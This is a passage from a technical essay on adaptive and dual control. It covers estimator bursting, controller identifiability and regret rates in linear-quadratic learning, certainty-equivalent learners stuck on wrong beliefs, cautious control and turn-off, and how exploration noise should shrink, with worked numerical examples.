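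Tsakalis compared several of these remedies on one simulated plant, dy/dt = u + disturbance. For 85 time units the reference was weak and the disturbance was −5y, which acted like strong damping. The estimator learned to compensate with positive feedback of about 4y. For the next 15 time units the reference was strong and the disturbance was zero, so the positive feedback made the loop unstable. The cycle then repeated. With a fixed projection set, a large burst came at the start of every strong phase. A dead zone greatly reduced the bursts, but the tracking error in the strong phases reached almost 2, twice the size of the reference.

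The best results came from storing informative data. Instead of discounting old data as a forgetting estimator does, the algorithm kept a set of parameter values consistent with all past measurements and a known bound on the noise, and confined its estimates to that set. The first burst was as bad as with fixed projection, but the data from it ruled out so many parameter values that later drift could not reach the dangerous region. When Tsakalis started the simulation with the strong phase, no large burst occurred, but the algorithm learned less and smaller errors persisted for longer. If the noise exceeds its assumed bound, the stored constraints can contradict each other and the algorithm has to start again. The method's guarantees apply only to a plant that does not change, because old data from a changing plant can rule out the current true parameter values.

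Dozal-Mejorada and Ydstie propose a compromise between freezing and storage. They run two models, one for control and one as a supervisor, and update the control model only when its squared prediction error exceeds the supervisor's by a set factor, typically between two and five. A larger factor means fewer updates and worse performance. They prove that the signals stay bounded if the disturbances are bounded and the mismatch between model and plant is small, but they still recommend some leakage to avoid bursts.

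Injected signals address the cause directly by restoring the missing variety, but they deliberately disturb the plant and must also be strong enough. Annaswamy and Fradkov cite a 1986 result by Narendra and Annaswamy that, when a plant's full state is measurable, all signals stay bounded if the level of excitation exceeds k₀ times the largest disturbance, where k₀ depends on the desired closed loop. For a loop with one state and speed d, k₀ is 1/d. A constant disturbance v displaces such a loop by v/d, so the condition requires the reference to move the state by more than the disturbance does. In a noisy plant that can be a lot of movement, and Rohrs's simulations show that its frequency matters too.

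### Four conditions for bursting

Anderson's cycle depends on four conditions, and each can be checked in a learning system of any kind:

1. Learning continues. The estimates keep changing, and the changes affect how the system acts.
2. The data lose variety. Successful control leaves some direction with too little excitation to outweigh the disturbances.
3. The estimate drifts while performance looks good.
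4. The failure produces the data that repair it.

A system that meets only some of these conditions may still fail, but through a different mechanism that needs different remedies. A controller with frozen estimates can become unstable when its plant changes, even though its estimates do not drift. Åström's random model bursts and recovers without losing variety. In Rohrs's simulations, the estimate drifts while the output stays steady, as in Anderson's cycle, but the published runs end in instability and show no recovery.

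Repair can also fail because no burst occurs. Dozal-Mejorada and Ydstie describe adaptive loops in which the parameters drift indefinitely without ever fully destabilising the system. The drift continues because the signals remain too weak to correct the estimates, and the loop's output gives an operator no reason to check them.

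## When does it matter that a learner cannot identify its world?

Missing information is harmless when the same action is best under every model that fits the data. The drifting estimates in Anderson's cycle caused trouble because they changed the feedback gain. An estimate that drifts without changing the gain can stay wrong indefinitely without doing harm.

### Good control with wrong parameters

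If the only goal for the earlier plant, x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + noise, is to keep x close to zero, the best controller cancels the movement it predicts, with u = −(a/b)·x, and leaves only the noise. Engineers call this minimum-variance control. The controller depends only on the ratio a/b. If the true values of (a, b) are (1.2, 1), the estimates (0.3, 0.25) and (2.4, 2) are both badly wrong but still give the correct gain of 1.2.

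The data also correct a wrong ratio, the one error that matters for this goal. A certainty-equivalent controller of this kind always predicts a loop coefficient of zero, so a wrong ratio produces prediction errors, which the estimator then reduces. The self-tuning regulator, which Åström and Wittenmark described in 1973, can reach good control in this way without ever finding the true parameters. *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (Ziemann and Sandberg, 2022) cites a 1986 result by Gevers and Ljung that the best experiment for minimum-variance control is to run the minimum-variance controller itself.

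Most practical goals also count the effort of control. Linear-quadratic control minimises the average of q·x² + r·u², and its best gain depends on a and b separately. With a = 0.6, b = 1, q = 0.82 and r = 1, the optimal gain k is 0.3 and the loop coefficient f = a − bk is also 0.3. Let p·x² be the extra future cost of starting from x. At the optimum,

p = q + r·k² + f²·p

r·k = b·p·f

Given k and f, the first equation gives p = 0.91/0.91 = 1. The second then gives b = 1, and a = f + bk = 0.6. So unless f is zero, no other plant has both the same loop coefficient under this feedback and the same optimal gain.

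Polderman established the general version in 1986 for plants whose state matrix A is invertible. *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis, 2018) extended it to all linear plants. A learner whose average cost approaches the optimum can narrow the plant down to a set of dimension (n − rank A)·m, where n is the number of states and m is the number of inputs. When A is invertible, this dimension is zero and only the true plant remains.

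In linear-quadratic control, therefore, a certainty-equivalent learner whose model fits the data but is wrong generally has the wrong gain too. The optimal feedback does not produce the data that would correct the model.

### Controller identifiability

The plants (0.45, 0.5), (0.6, 1) and (0.9, 2) all have a loop coefficient of 0.3 at a gain of 0.3, so they look identical there, as P and Q do at a gain of 0.7. But with the same costs, their optimal gains are about 0.18, 0.30 and 0.36.

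Liu turns this observation into a test. The gain derivative DK[v] is the rate at which the optimal gain changes as the unknown parameter moves in direction v. Controller identifiability holds if the gain derivative is zero in every invisible direction:

A[v] − B[v]K = 0 implies DK[v] = 0

In an invisible direction the derivative has a simple form. With F for the closed-loop matrix and P for the matrix version of p,

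(R + BᵀPB)·DK[v] = B[v]ᵀPF

For the scalar plant this becomes DK[v] = v_b·p·f / (r + b²p), where v_b is the change in b. Along the invisible direction (0.3, 1) the derivative is 0.3/2 = 0.15, so the test fails. It fails for almost every scalar plant with both coefficients unknown, because the derivative is zero only if f is zero, which requires a = 0. When a = 0, the next state doesn't depend on the current one, so the best input is zero whatever the value of b.

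Knowing one coefficient removes the problem. If b is known, v_b is zero and no invisible direction is left. If a is known, a change in b alters the loop coefficient by −k·v_b, which is visible unless k is zero. In *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently*, Cassel, Cohen and Koren (2020) found the same pattern for larger plants. A learner can achieve low regret when only A is unknown, or when only B is unknown and the optimal gain matrix has full rank. If that matrix is close to losing rank, so that the controller hardly acts in some direction, any algorithm that must learn B incurs high regret.

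Liu also proves the test is exact, although it uses only a derivative. It holds if and only if all nearby plants that look the same under the optimal feedback share the same optimal controller. When A is invertible, the test holds only if every parameter that affects A or B is visible under that feedback. Ignorance of the plant can therefore be harmless only when A is singular. In one of Liu's examples, part of the plant follows y(t+1) = b·u(t) + noise. Since y(t+1) does not depend on y(t), any input there only adds cost, so the controller sets u(t) to zero and never needs to learn b.

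### Three rates of regret

Liu's main theorem describes the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve over T steps given this ignorance. The controller starts with a known nominal model, and the worst case is taken over all true parameters within a distance ε·T^(−1/4) of it. With ε = 1 and T = 1,000,000, that distance is about 0.03.

| Condition at the nominal model | Growth of regret | Value at T = 1,000,000, before constants |
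|---|---|---|
| The gain derivative is zero in every direction | Bounded | Does not grow |
| The gain derivative is nonzero, but zero in every invisible direction | log T | About 14 |
| The gain derivative is nonzero in some invisible direction | √T | 1,000 |

In a neighbourhood of this size, a controller that keeps its nominal gain and never learns has a gain error of order T^(−1/4). Regret rises with the square of this error, so it is about T^(−1/2) per step and √T in total. In the √T case, then, no learning algorithm improves on this controller's growth rate.

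Logarithmic regret arises when ordinary operation reveals everything that affects the gain. After t steps the squared error is about 1/t, so its sum over T steps is about log T. Liu's algorithm achieves logarithmic regret by estimating only the visible part of the parameter and holding each controller fixed for twice as long as the last. In simulations, its total parameter error levelled off near the size of the part it did not estimate, while the error in its gain kept falling.

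The √T lower bound comes from the price of information. Let R be the regret of some policy. Departures from the optimal feedback supply information about the invisible direction in proportion to R at most, and gain differences within the neighbourhood supply at most another multiple of √T. The squared error in the gain is therefore at least of order 1/(R + √T), and over T steps this costs

R ≥ c·T / (R + √T)

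for some constant c, ignoring smaller terms. If R were much smaller than √T, the right-hand side would be about c·√T, which is a contradiction.

Ziemann and Sandberg had already identified this obstruction. They call an optimal policy uninformative if the data it generates lack information that the controller needs. They show that any policy that gathers much more information than the optimal policy incurs regret, and they derive lower bounds on regret of order √T, including for some plants whose state the controller cannot fully measure. In earlier work on plants with a known A, they had asked whether a controller can always attain regret of order log T when this obstruction is absent. Liu shows that it can in the local setting, and extends the answer to plants with both matrices unknown.

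When regret is of order √T, the average regret per step still falls as T grows. For example, 1,000 units of regret over a million steps average 0.001 per step. Controller identifiability therefore determines how much regret learning incurs, and a learner that accepts this regret can still approach optimal control.

### Information that vanishes near the optimum

Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, study learners that design a controller from a fixed set of recorded runs. For N runs, they prove that the excess cost in the worst case near a given plant is at least

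¼ · Tr(H·I⁻¹) / N

once N is large enough. H measures how sensitive the control cost is to errors in the parameters, and I is the Fisher information in one run. Information matters only in directions where H is positive.

In one example from Lee and colleagues, the recorded runs come from a feedback controller that is close to optimal. The information about a parameter falls to zero while H can remain positive, so the bound on the excess cost grows to infinity as the information approaches zero. They restore the information by adding probing noise.

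Probing sometimes helps only partly. Lee and colleagues also examine a plant in which raising a sensor setting s increases sensitivity and reduces information. As s becomes large, H grows like 86s and the information under the optimal policy shrinks like 18.6/s². Doubling s therefore multiplies the runs needed for a given excess cost by eight, although the optimal cost approaches a constant. Probing noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises the information by only about a tenth, to 20.4/s². A standard deviation of 10 raises it to 194/s², but the information still falls towards zero as s grows.

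### Settling on a wrong belief

A learner that never gives up short-term performance to gain information can stop improving altogether. Suppose the true plant is (0.9, 2) and the current estimate is (0.6, 1). A certainty-equivalent controller applies the gain 0.3 and observes the loop coefficient it predicted, 0.3, so nothing in its data contradicts the estimate. With unit noise, its average loss is 1.00 per step, when 0.98 is possible. The difference is two per cent, but it adds up to almost 19,000 units over a million steps.

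Control theorists found this weakness in certainty equivalence decades ago. Faradonbeh and colleagues cite a 1985 paper by Becker, Kumar and Wei among those that showed it could be inefficient, and credit Bittanti and Campi with observing that it can fail to reject a wrong estimate. They prove that such wrong estimates occupy zero volume in parameter space, but the controller may still settle on one, because fitting the data pulls its estimate towards the models that agree with the data. They also prove that adding small random changes to the estimates, shrinking over time, lets the controller escape these wrong estimates.

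Pricing gives a clearer example, with larger losses. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, consider a seller who sets a price x and learns about a linear demand curve from noisy sales. Suppose true demand is 1 − x and production costs nothing. The best price is 0.5, which sells 0.5 units for a profit of 0.25. But suppose the seller believes that demand is 1.5 − 3x, so that a price of 0.5 would sell nothing. The best price under that belief is 1.5/6 = 0.25, and the seller expects to sell 0.75 units. True demand at 0.25 is also 0.75, so sales match the forecast on average, but the seller earns 0.1875, a quarter less than the maximum.

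Kaji and colleagues prove that, for any fixed degree of impatience, a seller who cares about the future may still experiment too little to escape a wrong belief. The cost of a small experiment and the value of its information are both proportional to the square of its size. As the seller becomes more confident, the information becomes worth too little to justify the variation needed to learn the slope. A sufficiently confident belief near the wrong one can therefore persist with probability arbitrarily close to one. Under their regularity conditions, a seller following the fully optimal policy never learns the true slope, though the theorem allows the final belief to be close to it. Only an infinitely patient seller has reason to learn the slope completely. They note that outside data, competitors' actions or compulsory experiments could change the result.

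Such a policy can be optimal on average and still serve an individual seller badly. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) points out that a seller may face only one market, and so may prefer a policy that is certain to learn even if its average performance is lower. The economist Michael Rothschild connected pricing with bandit problems in 1974. In these problems, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees only the chosen arm's reward.

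*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) determines when a greedy learner, which always chooses the arm that currently looks best, gets stuck in problems with a known, finite list of possible reward functions. A decoy is a false reward function that gives the correct average reward for the arm it ranks best, even though that arm is actually inferior. The belief 1.5 − 3x is a decoy, and its decoy arm is the price 0.25. If the list contains a decoy and the learner starts with one sample of each arm, it has a positive probability of choosing the decoy arm forever. Its regret then grows in proportion to T. If there is no decoy, regret grows no faster than log T.

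The probability of getting stuck can be very small. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy learning fails for almost all instances of several standard bandit problems without context, but succeeds in linear problems where the context, such as the type of customer, varies enough from round to round. That variation provides excitation without any deliberate experiment.

In online retail, a learner may keep gathering the data it needs or stop too early. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) describes earlier work by den Boer and Zwart on selling a limited stock over repeated seasons. The best price changes as the stock runs down, so a slightly modified certainty-equivalent seller keeps learning about demand. But an agent that stops bidding for adverts gets no clicks, so it learns nothing more about the adverts' value. If it stopped because it underestimated that value, it never gets the data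 to correct the mistake.

Bursting at least produces data that correct the estimate. But a seller at the decoy price sees steady profits and accurate forecasts, so reviewing either would not reveal a problem.

### When harmless ignorance becomes costly

Ignorance is harmless only for a particular plant, goal and controller, and a change in any of them can make it matter. A new goal can make it matter even if nothing physical changes. The minimum-variance controller from the earlier example holds the plant (1.2, 1) perfectly with the estimate (0.3, 0.25). If its operator switches to the cost x² + u² to save effort, the calculation gives a gain of only 0.077, because the estimated plant settles quickly by itself. The true loop coefficient becomes 1.2 − 0.077 = 1.12, so each deviation grows by 12 per cent a step. The old goal required only the ratio a/b, which the estimate had right, but the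 new goal also depends on the separate values of a and b.

A parameter that had no effect can start to matter when the plant changes. In one of Liu's examples, the second state variable receives 0.3ν times the first state variable plus ν times the input, where ν is unknown. At the nominal gain of 0.3 these two terms cancel, so ν cannot be detected and does not matter. If another parameter changes by μ, the best gain changes too and the terms no longer cancel. Ignoring ν then causes a gain error of about μν/4. This error is small when μ and ν are small, but it explains why Liu's general guarantee of logarithmic regret applies to a shrinking neighbourhood. Over a neighbourhood of fixed size, such an error could add a constant amount to the regret at every step.

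A new controller can expose errors that no earlier test revealed. Anderson illustrated this with two transfer functions, which are descriptions of how a plant responds to its input. They look alike in open loop, with no feedback connected, but behave differently at a feedback gain of 100. A pair with this property is easy to construct. Let one plant be

dy/dt = −y + u

and let the other be the same, except that the input first passes through two lags of 0.03 time units each. If an engineer switches the input from 0 to 1, the outputs never differ by more than about five per cent of their final value. With the feedback u = −K·y, the difference grows with the gain:

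| Gain K | Without lags | With lags |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Decays at rate 11 | Decays at rate 9.5 |
| 20 | Decays at rate 21 | Decays at rate 6.9 |
| 50 | Decays at rate 51 | Decays at rate 2.2 |
| 100 | Decays at rate 101 | Grows at rate 2.5 |

The simple model works well for designing a controller with gain 10 but is dangerous for designing one with gain 100, because the plant with lags becomes unstable at a gain of about 71.

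Two plants can also behave very differently in open loop but almost identically under feedback. Without control, dy/dt = −y + u settles, while dy/dt = y + u grows without limit. With a feedback gain of 100, their deviations decay at rates of 101 and 99. Whether a model is accurate enough therefore depends on the controller that will use it.

### Changing the controller in small steps

Since a model may be valid only near the controller that produced its data, it is safer to change the controller a little, check the result and update the model before going further. With the lagged plant, an engineer who raises the gain from 10 to 20 expects deviations to decay at rate 21, but they oscillate and decay at rate 6.9. The loop is still stable, and the discrepancy is a clear reason to stop and look for missing dynamics. An engineer who raises the gain straight from 10 to 100 does not see this discrepancy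 before making the larger change.

For the scalar plant, the risk of a step can be calculated. Suppose long operation at gain k has established the loop coefficient f. At a new gain k′, the true coefficient is f − b(k′ − k), while the model predicts f − b̂(k′ − k). The error in the prediction is therefore

(b̂ − b)·(k′ − k)

The error in the predicted loop coefficient is the error in the model multiplied by the size of the change. If the engineer knows that b̂ is within 1 of the true value, then after moving the gain by 0.1, the loop coefficient will be within 0.1 of the prediction. The step is safe if the predicted coefficient is between −0.9 and 0.9. Liu's algorithm uses a similar bound, keeping its controllers close to the nominal one so that the ignored part of the parameter cannot distort the estimates much.

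Each change in gain also reveals b, as it did for P and Q. Smaller changes are safer but take longer to check. For the plant (0.6, 1), raising the gain from 0.3 to 0.4 lets the engineer estimate b with a standard error of 0.25 after about 1,500 time steps. Raising it by 0.05 instead requires about 6,000 time steps for the same precision.

The calculation assumes that the plant has the same form as the model. The lagged plant does not, and one coefficient is not enough to predict its response to a higher gain. So the engineer has to compare the whole response, including any oscillation, with the prediction after each change, even when the calculated risk is small.

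## What does dual control recommend?

Small changes to a controller provide information, but a trial gain may perform worse than the current one. Dual control is the theory of how much performance to give up for that information. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum founded it in 1960 with a problem in which every action both moves the plant and changes the information the controller will have about it later. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, use this dual effect to distinguish dual controllers from ordinary feedback controllers, which use the measurements they already have. A dual controller also takes account of future measurements, so it can choose an action that gives a worse result now because the data will improve later decisions.

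### Planning over states and beliefs

The smallest useful example is a plant without memory,

y = b·u + noise

with a target of 1, noise of variance 1 and an unknown b. The controller's belief about b is a normal distribution with mean b̂ and variance P. After it applies u and observes y, the belief becomes

P′ = P / (1 + P·u²)

b̂′ = b̂ + P′·u·(y − b̂·u)

An input of zero leaves the belief as it was. A larger input always reduces the variance more, whatever y turns out to be.

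Let Vₙ(b̂, P) be the lowest expected cost over n remaining steps, with V₀ = 0. It satisfies the equation

Vₙ(b̂, P) = min over u of { E[(y − 1)²] + E[Vₙ₋₁(b̂′, P′)] }

The first term is the immediate cost. The second contains the value of information, because u affects the belief from which the remaining steps begin.

Suppose that b̂ = 0 and P = 4, so the sign of the input's effect is unknown. Any nonzero input raises the expected cost of the next step, so with one step left the best choice is zero. An input of 0.5 adds 1 to that cost but halves the variance. The new estimate will usually differ from zero, and the controller can use it to reduce the expected cost of each later step, apart from noise, from 1 to about 0.66. The probe therefore lowers the total expected cost if at least three steps remain after it.

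The equation is rarely possible to solve. Ritschel (2025) explains in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a lecture course at the Technical University of Denmark, that it has no analytical solution and that the computation needed for a numerical one rises steeply with the number of dimensions. In the example, a grid with 100 values each of b̂ and P has 10,000 points. For the plant x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + noise with both coefficients unknown, the grid must cover the state, two estimates, two variances and a covariance, so it has 10¹² points. With three state variables and six unknown parameters, there are 30 dimensions and 10⁶⁰ points, even if the controller measures the state exactly. At every point, the computer must also search over inputs and average over the possible outputs.

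### Caution and turn-off

One part of the problem does have a simple solution. At the last step there is no later use for information, so the best input minimises the immediate expected cost, which is

(b̂·u − 1)² + P·u² + 1

The middle term is the cost of not knowing b, and it grows with the size of the input. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cautious rule:

u = b̂ / (b̂² + P)

Certainty equivalence leaves out the middle term and applies u = 1/b̂. With b̂ = 0.5 that is always 2, while the cautious input depends on P:

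| Variance P | Cautious input | Expected cost, cautious | Expected cost at u = 2 | Next variance, cautious | Next variance at u = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 16 | 3.79 | 0.24 |

The losses exclude the noise, and doing nothing gives a loss of 1. At P = 4, the certainty-equivalent controller's average loss is sixteen times that of doing nothing, but after a single step it has a fairly accurate estimate of b. The cautious controller avoids this large loss, but its estimate of b barely improves.

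If b is constant, the variance can't rise, so the cautious controller usually has time to recover. If b changes, each step adds some new uncertainty, and the controller has to learn fast enough to offset it. Under the cautious rule, one observation removes

P²u² / (1 + P·u²)

from the variance, and this amount never exceeds b̂². For b̂ = 0.5 the limit is 0.25, but for b̂ = 0.1 it is only 0.01. Suppose b wanders by about 0.2 a step, which adds 0.04 to the variance each time. While the estimate is near 0.1, the variance then grows by at least 0.03 a step. If it starts at 0.2, the cautious input falls from 0.48 to about 0.03 within 100 steps. Less input brings less information, more uncertainty and still less input. Engineers call this turn-off. Ritschel concludes that cautious control suits plants whose parameters are constant or nearly so, and is unsuitable for time-varying plants in general.

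Even a constant plant is not entirely safe. When P is large, P·u is close to b̂, and the update becomes approximately

b̂′ ≈ b̂·(1 + e)

where e is the noise in the latest output. If e is normal with variance 1, a typical step multiplies the size of the estimate by about 0.81, although its average does not change. As the estimate shrinks the input shrinks with it, and the controller can get stuck near zero while the variance hardly falls.

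Simulations of helicopters have produced turn-off in a constant plant. The rotor shakes the aircraft at regular frequencies, and small, rapid changes in blade pitch can cancel part of the vibration if the controller knows how each change affects it. Mookerjee, Bar-Shalom and Molusis (1985), in *Dual control and prevention of the turn-off phenomenon*, simplified this relationship to a linear one with several inputs and outputs and constant but unknown parameters. Mookerjee (1988), in *Dual adaptive control*, reports that the cautious controller turned off in many cases and its estimates converged slowly, whereas the dual controller avoided both problems and did better in Monte Carlo comparisons. *An investigation of adaptive controllers for helicopter vibration* describes simulations with linear and nonlinear models in which cautious control sometimes gave unacceptable results. A dual controller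 did significantly better than the cautious one in a simple example with one control.

Later tests on the same application had the opposite result. Leyland (1992), in *Comparison of Three Controllers Applied to Helicopter Vibration*, generated random linear plants with six inputs and twelve outputs and let their coefficients drift. With few exceptions, the certainty-equivalent controller reduced vibration the most and was the most reliable. Leyland also gave the controllers a deliberately bad starting model, with errors of up to 1 in coefficients no larger than about 0.03. The certainty-equivalent controller failed to converge, but caution and probing didn't help and sometimes made matters worse. Leyland attributes this to the cautious and dual controllers using too simple a description of the uncertainty for plants with so many independent coefficients. An earlier study by Davis, which Leyland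 cites, used a detailed helicopter simulation and found no apparent advantage for any of the three controllers.

So the case for dual control here is narrower than Mookerjee's results alone suggest. A dual controller can prevent turn-off, but it needs a reasonable estimate of its own uncertainty, P. If P is badly wrong, a rule that depends on it may do worse than one that ignores it.

### Practical approximations

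Wittenmark (2002) points out in *Adaptive dual control* that the full problem is intractable, so engineers look for simpler rules that keep its main features. Many of these rules add some form of probing to the cautious controller. A convenient case for comparing them is b̂ = 0.5 and P = 4, where the cautious input is 0.12. None of these rules includes a check that a probe is safe, which is a separate problem.

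The crudest rule sets a minimum size for the input. If the minimum is 0.5, the controller raises an input of 0.12 to 0.5 and gets about 18 times as much information from the step. Ritschel notes that the rule does not prevent turn-off but adds a disturbance when turn-off happens.

Another rule bounds the uncertainty itself. For example, a designer might require each step to at least halve a large variance. This means P·u² ≥ 1, so the input must be at least 0.5 here too. The larger input raises the expected cost of the step from 0.94 to 1.56. Unlike a fixed minimum, this rule allows smaller inputs when P is larger, because a larger variance takes less data to halve.

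A designer can also put information into the cost. Suppose the controller receives a credit of λ times the factor 1 + P·u² by which a step divides the variance. The best input is then

u = b̂ / (b̂² + (1 − λ)·P)

With λ = 0 this is the cautious rule, and with λ = 1 it is certainty equivalence. Ritschel derives a formula of the same kind for plants with many parameters. When P is large, λ is hard to choose because the input is sensitive to it. In the example, λ = 0.9 gives an input of 0.77, λ = 1 gives 2 and λ = 1.05 gives 10. The formula breaks down at λ = 1.0625, where the credit for a larger input outweighs any loss of control.

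This formula also gives zero when b̂ is zero, exactly where probing matters most. A charge of λ·P′ for the variance that remains after the step works better. With b̂ = 0, P = 4 and λ = 1, the total cost apart from noise is

1 + 4u² + 4/(1 + 4u²)

which is 5 at u = 0 and falls to 4 at u = 0.5 and at u = −0.5. The controller has a reason to probe but no reason to prefer either direction. Ritschel warns that such costs can have several local minima and usually need numerical optimisation.

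Adding a random signal to the cautious input avoids these calculations and works even when the estimate is zero. The designer still has to decide how strong to make the signal and whether to apply it all the time.

Multi-step lookahead comes closest to the original problem. For each candidate input, Bar-Shalom and Tse's approximation predicts the path of the plant and the uncertainty that will remain along it, then splits the expected cost into three parts. The deterministic part is the cost if the predictions are right. The caution part usually rises with the size of the input, and the probing part falls. The controller picks the input with the lowest total. A run of 20 periods with three state variables and six unknown parameters took about 45 seconds on a Univac 1108, a mainframe of the time.

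They tested the method on a plant that starts at zero and follows

x(t+1) = 0.7·x(t) + b·u(t) + 3.5 + noise

for two steps, with a cost on the state and a smaller cost on the input. The algorithms differed only in how they chose the first input. The prior variance of b was 0.5, and the costs below are averages over 10,000 simulated runs:

| Choice of first input | Input if b̂ = −0.5 | Cost | Input if b̂ = 0 | Cost |
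|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent | 5.30 | 17.18 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Cautious | 2.69 | 12.53 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Lookahead approximation | 2.00 | 12.65 | 2.40 | 18.70 |
| Best found by search | 2.46 | 12.50 | 1.67 | 17.60 |

With b̂ = −0.5, the cautious controller is almost optimal even though it does not probe, because the input it chooses for control also reveals b. Bar-Shalom and Tse call this accidental learning. With b̂ = 0 there is no accidental learning, and the lookahead controller's cost is more than a fifth lower than the cautious controller's. In the other six of their seven settings, the cautious controller did better than the lookahead approximation, by at most eight per cent. Two steps leave little time to use what a probe reveals, so the test understates the value of probing over a long run. But it also shows that an approximate dual controller can be worse than a simple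 cautious one when ordinary control already supplies the information.

### How fast should exploration noise shrink?

For linear plants with a quadratic cost, a much simpler method performs nearly as well as any other over a long run. The controller acts on its current estimate and adds random noise to the input, reducing the noise over time. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) explains how fast to reduce it.

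Suppose the noise has variance σ² for T steps. Exploration costs about σ² a step, or T·σ² in total. The information that the noise supplies about the hidden part of the plant is also proportional to T·σ², so the squared error of the estimate is about 1/(T·σ²). Mania and colleagues prove that, once the estimate is good enough, the extra cost of acting on it is proportional to the squared error. Over T steps this adds up to about 1/σ². Ignoring constants, the regret is therefore

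T·σ² + 1/σ²

The sum is smallest when σ² = 1/√T, which makes each term √T. With stronger noise the controller explores too much, and with weaker noise its estimate stays poor for too long.

A controller that doesn't know T in advance can let the variance fall as it goes. If the variance at step t is t^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, the exploration cost adds up to about T^(1−α). The information collected by step t is about t^(1−α), so the squared error is about t^(α−1), which adds up to about T^α. Before constants, the two costs over a million steps are:

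| Noise variance at step t | Cost of exploration | Cost of estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| t^(−1/3) | 10,000 | 100 |
| t^(−1/2) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| t^(−3/4) | 32 | 32,000 |

The two balance at α = 1/2. Earlier work by Dean and colleagues used t^(−1/3) and obtained regret of order T^(2/3), because their analysis of a more robust controller bounded the extra cost only by the estimation error, not by its square. That controller has an advantage early on because it tolerates larger errors. Mania and colleagues can guarantee that the certainty-equivalent controller stabilises the plant only when the estimate is accurate.

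More sophisticated exploration can't improve the rate. In *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, Simchowitz and Foster (2020) prove that, for any algorithm, every sufficiently non-degenerate plant has another near it on which the algorithm's regret is at least of order √T. Simple random noise achieves this rate, with the best possible dependence on the number of inputs and states. The nearby plants in their proof differ from the original only in invisible directions, as Q differs from P.

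Random noise does so well here partly because it only has to reveal what the plant's own noise doesn't. A plant with ten states and two inputs has 120 unknown coefficients. The plant's own noise quickly reveals 100 combinations of them, and only the remaining 20 depend on exploration. In general reinforcement learning, Simchowitz and Foster note, naive exploration can take exponentially long. For example, if an agent earns a reward only after 20 correct choices in a row between two options, random choices succeed about once in a million attempts. Small changes to the agent's current behaviour give no hint of where the reward is.

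### If the plant changes later

The proof of √T regret assumes that the plant never changes, which is why the controller can explore less and less. If the plant changes late in the run, the controller has very little exploration noise left to detect the change.

Suppose plant P turns into plant Q while the controller uses a gain of 0.7, so that only the exploration noise can reveal the change. With unit plant noise, the variances of the injected noise must sum to 16 over the steps after the change for the controller to estimate the new b with a standard error of 0.25. On the 1/√t schedule, this takes about 220 steps if the change comes at step 100, and about 16,000 steps if it comes at step 1,000,000.

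That calculation assumes the estimator restarts at the moment of the change. If it keeps all its data instead, the old data carry about 2,000 units of information by the millionth step, and another 16,000 steps of new data move the estimate less than one per cent of the way to the new value. An estimator that discounts old data avoids this problem but has the one that causes bursting. With a memory of 10,000 steps, its standard error for b rises from about 0.3 at step 1,000,000 to about 1 at step 100,000,000, because the most recent 10,000 steps carry less and less information.

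Restarting exploration when predictions begin to fail is a sensible precaution. It works for most changes, because they alter the loop and the plant's own noise makes them detectable. But a change from P to Q at a gain of 0.7 alters almost no prediction, so it would not restart exploration.

A plant that keeps changing needs noise that never dies out. Suppose b wanders and its variance grows by q at each step. With injected noise of variance σ², the estimator settles where the information it gains offsets the drift, at an error variance of about √q/σ. Ignoring constants again, the cost per step is

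√q/σ + σ²

and the best noise variance is about 0.63·q^(1/3). For a drift of 0.001 a step, q is 10⁻⁶ and the best variance is about 0.006. The 1/√t schedule falls below that level after about 25,000 steps and keeps falling. The constant noise brings the total cost to about 19,000 over a million steps, compared with an order of 1,000 for a plant that never changes. Regret then grows in proportion to time, and an engineer who judged the controller by its regret on a fixed plant would see the permanent noise as waste.

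### Designed probes and random ones

A designer who knows which parts of the model are uncertain can choose inputs to test them, instead of shaking everything at once. Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025), in *High Effort, Low Gain*, ask how much this helps when the true plant is one of a known, finite list. For a single rival model, the expected evidence from a sequence of inputs U is

UᵀWU

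plus a term from the plant's own noise, where the matrix W depends on how the rival differs from the truth. With a fixed budget of input power, the best sequence puts all of it along the eigenvector of W with the largest eigenvalue. Random inputs spread the power evenly and get the average eigenvalue. The gain from design is therefore the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the average, before the plant noise reduces it.

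In one example, a single coefficient is uncertain and only one input affects it. If the plant has no other inputs, all the eigenvalues are equal and random inputs are already optimal. If it has nine others, random inputs waste nine tenths of their power, and a designed input yields ten times as much evidence.

Their simulations show a similar contrast. When four candidate plants differed in only a few coefficients, designed inputs identified the true one much faster than random inputs across 100 runs. They then kept the true plant but drew 20 rivals at random around it. Designed inputs still helped, but much less, because the rivals differed from the true plant in all directions and left little for the design to target.

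The best probe also depends on the true plant, which the controller doesn't yet know. Chatzikiriakos and colleagues therefore design each batch of inputs as if the current best guess were correct. In their simulations this worked about as well as designing with knowledge of the true plant, and adding random inputs as a safeguard made it slightly worse. The optimisation is generally non-convex and can be hard to solve when there are many candidates. So designed probing is worth the effort mainly when someone already knows which part of the plant is uncertain. An engineer who suspects that a particular one of ten actuators is worn should test that actuator, while one who has no idea what might be wrong loses little by using random inputs.

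### Random actions and varied states

Random inputs help only if the plant responds to them, and a plant can smooth out even very strong ones. Elamvazhuthi (2026), in *Notes on Generative Modeling for Feedback Control and Planning*, demonstrates this with the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system. The input is a random number between −4 and 4, redrawn at short intervals. As the interval shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05 and then to 0.01 time units, the simulated paths cluster more tightly around the path with no input, so more frequent randomisation leads to less exploration.

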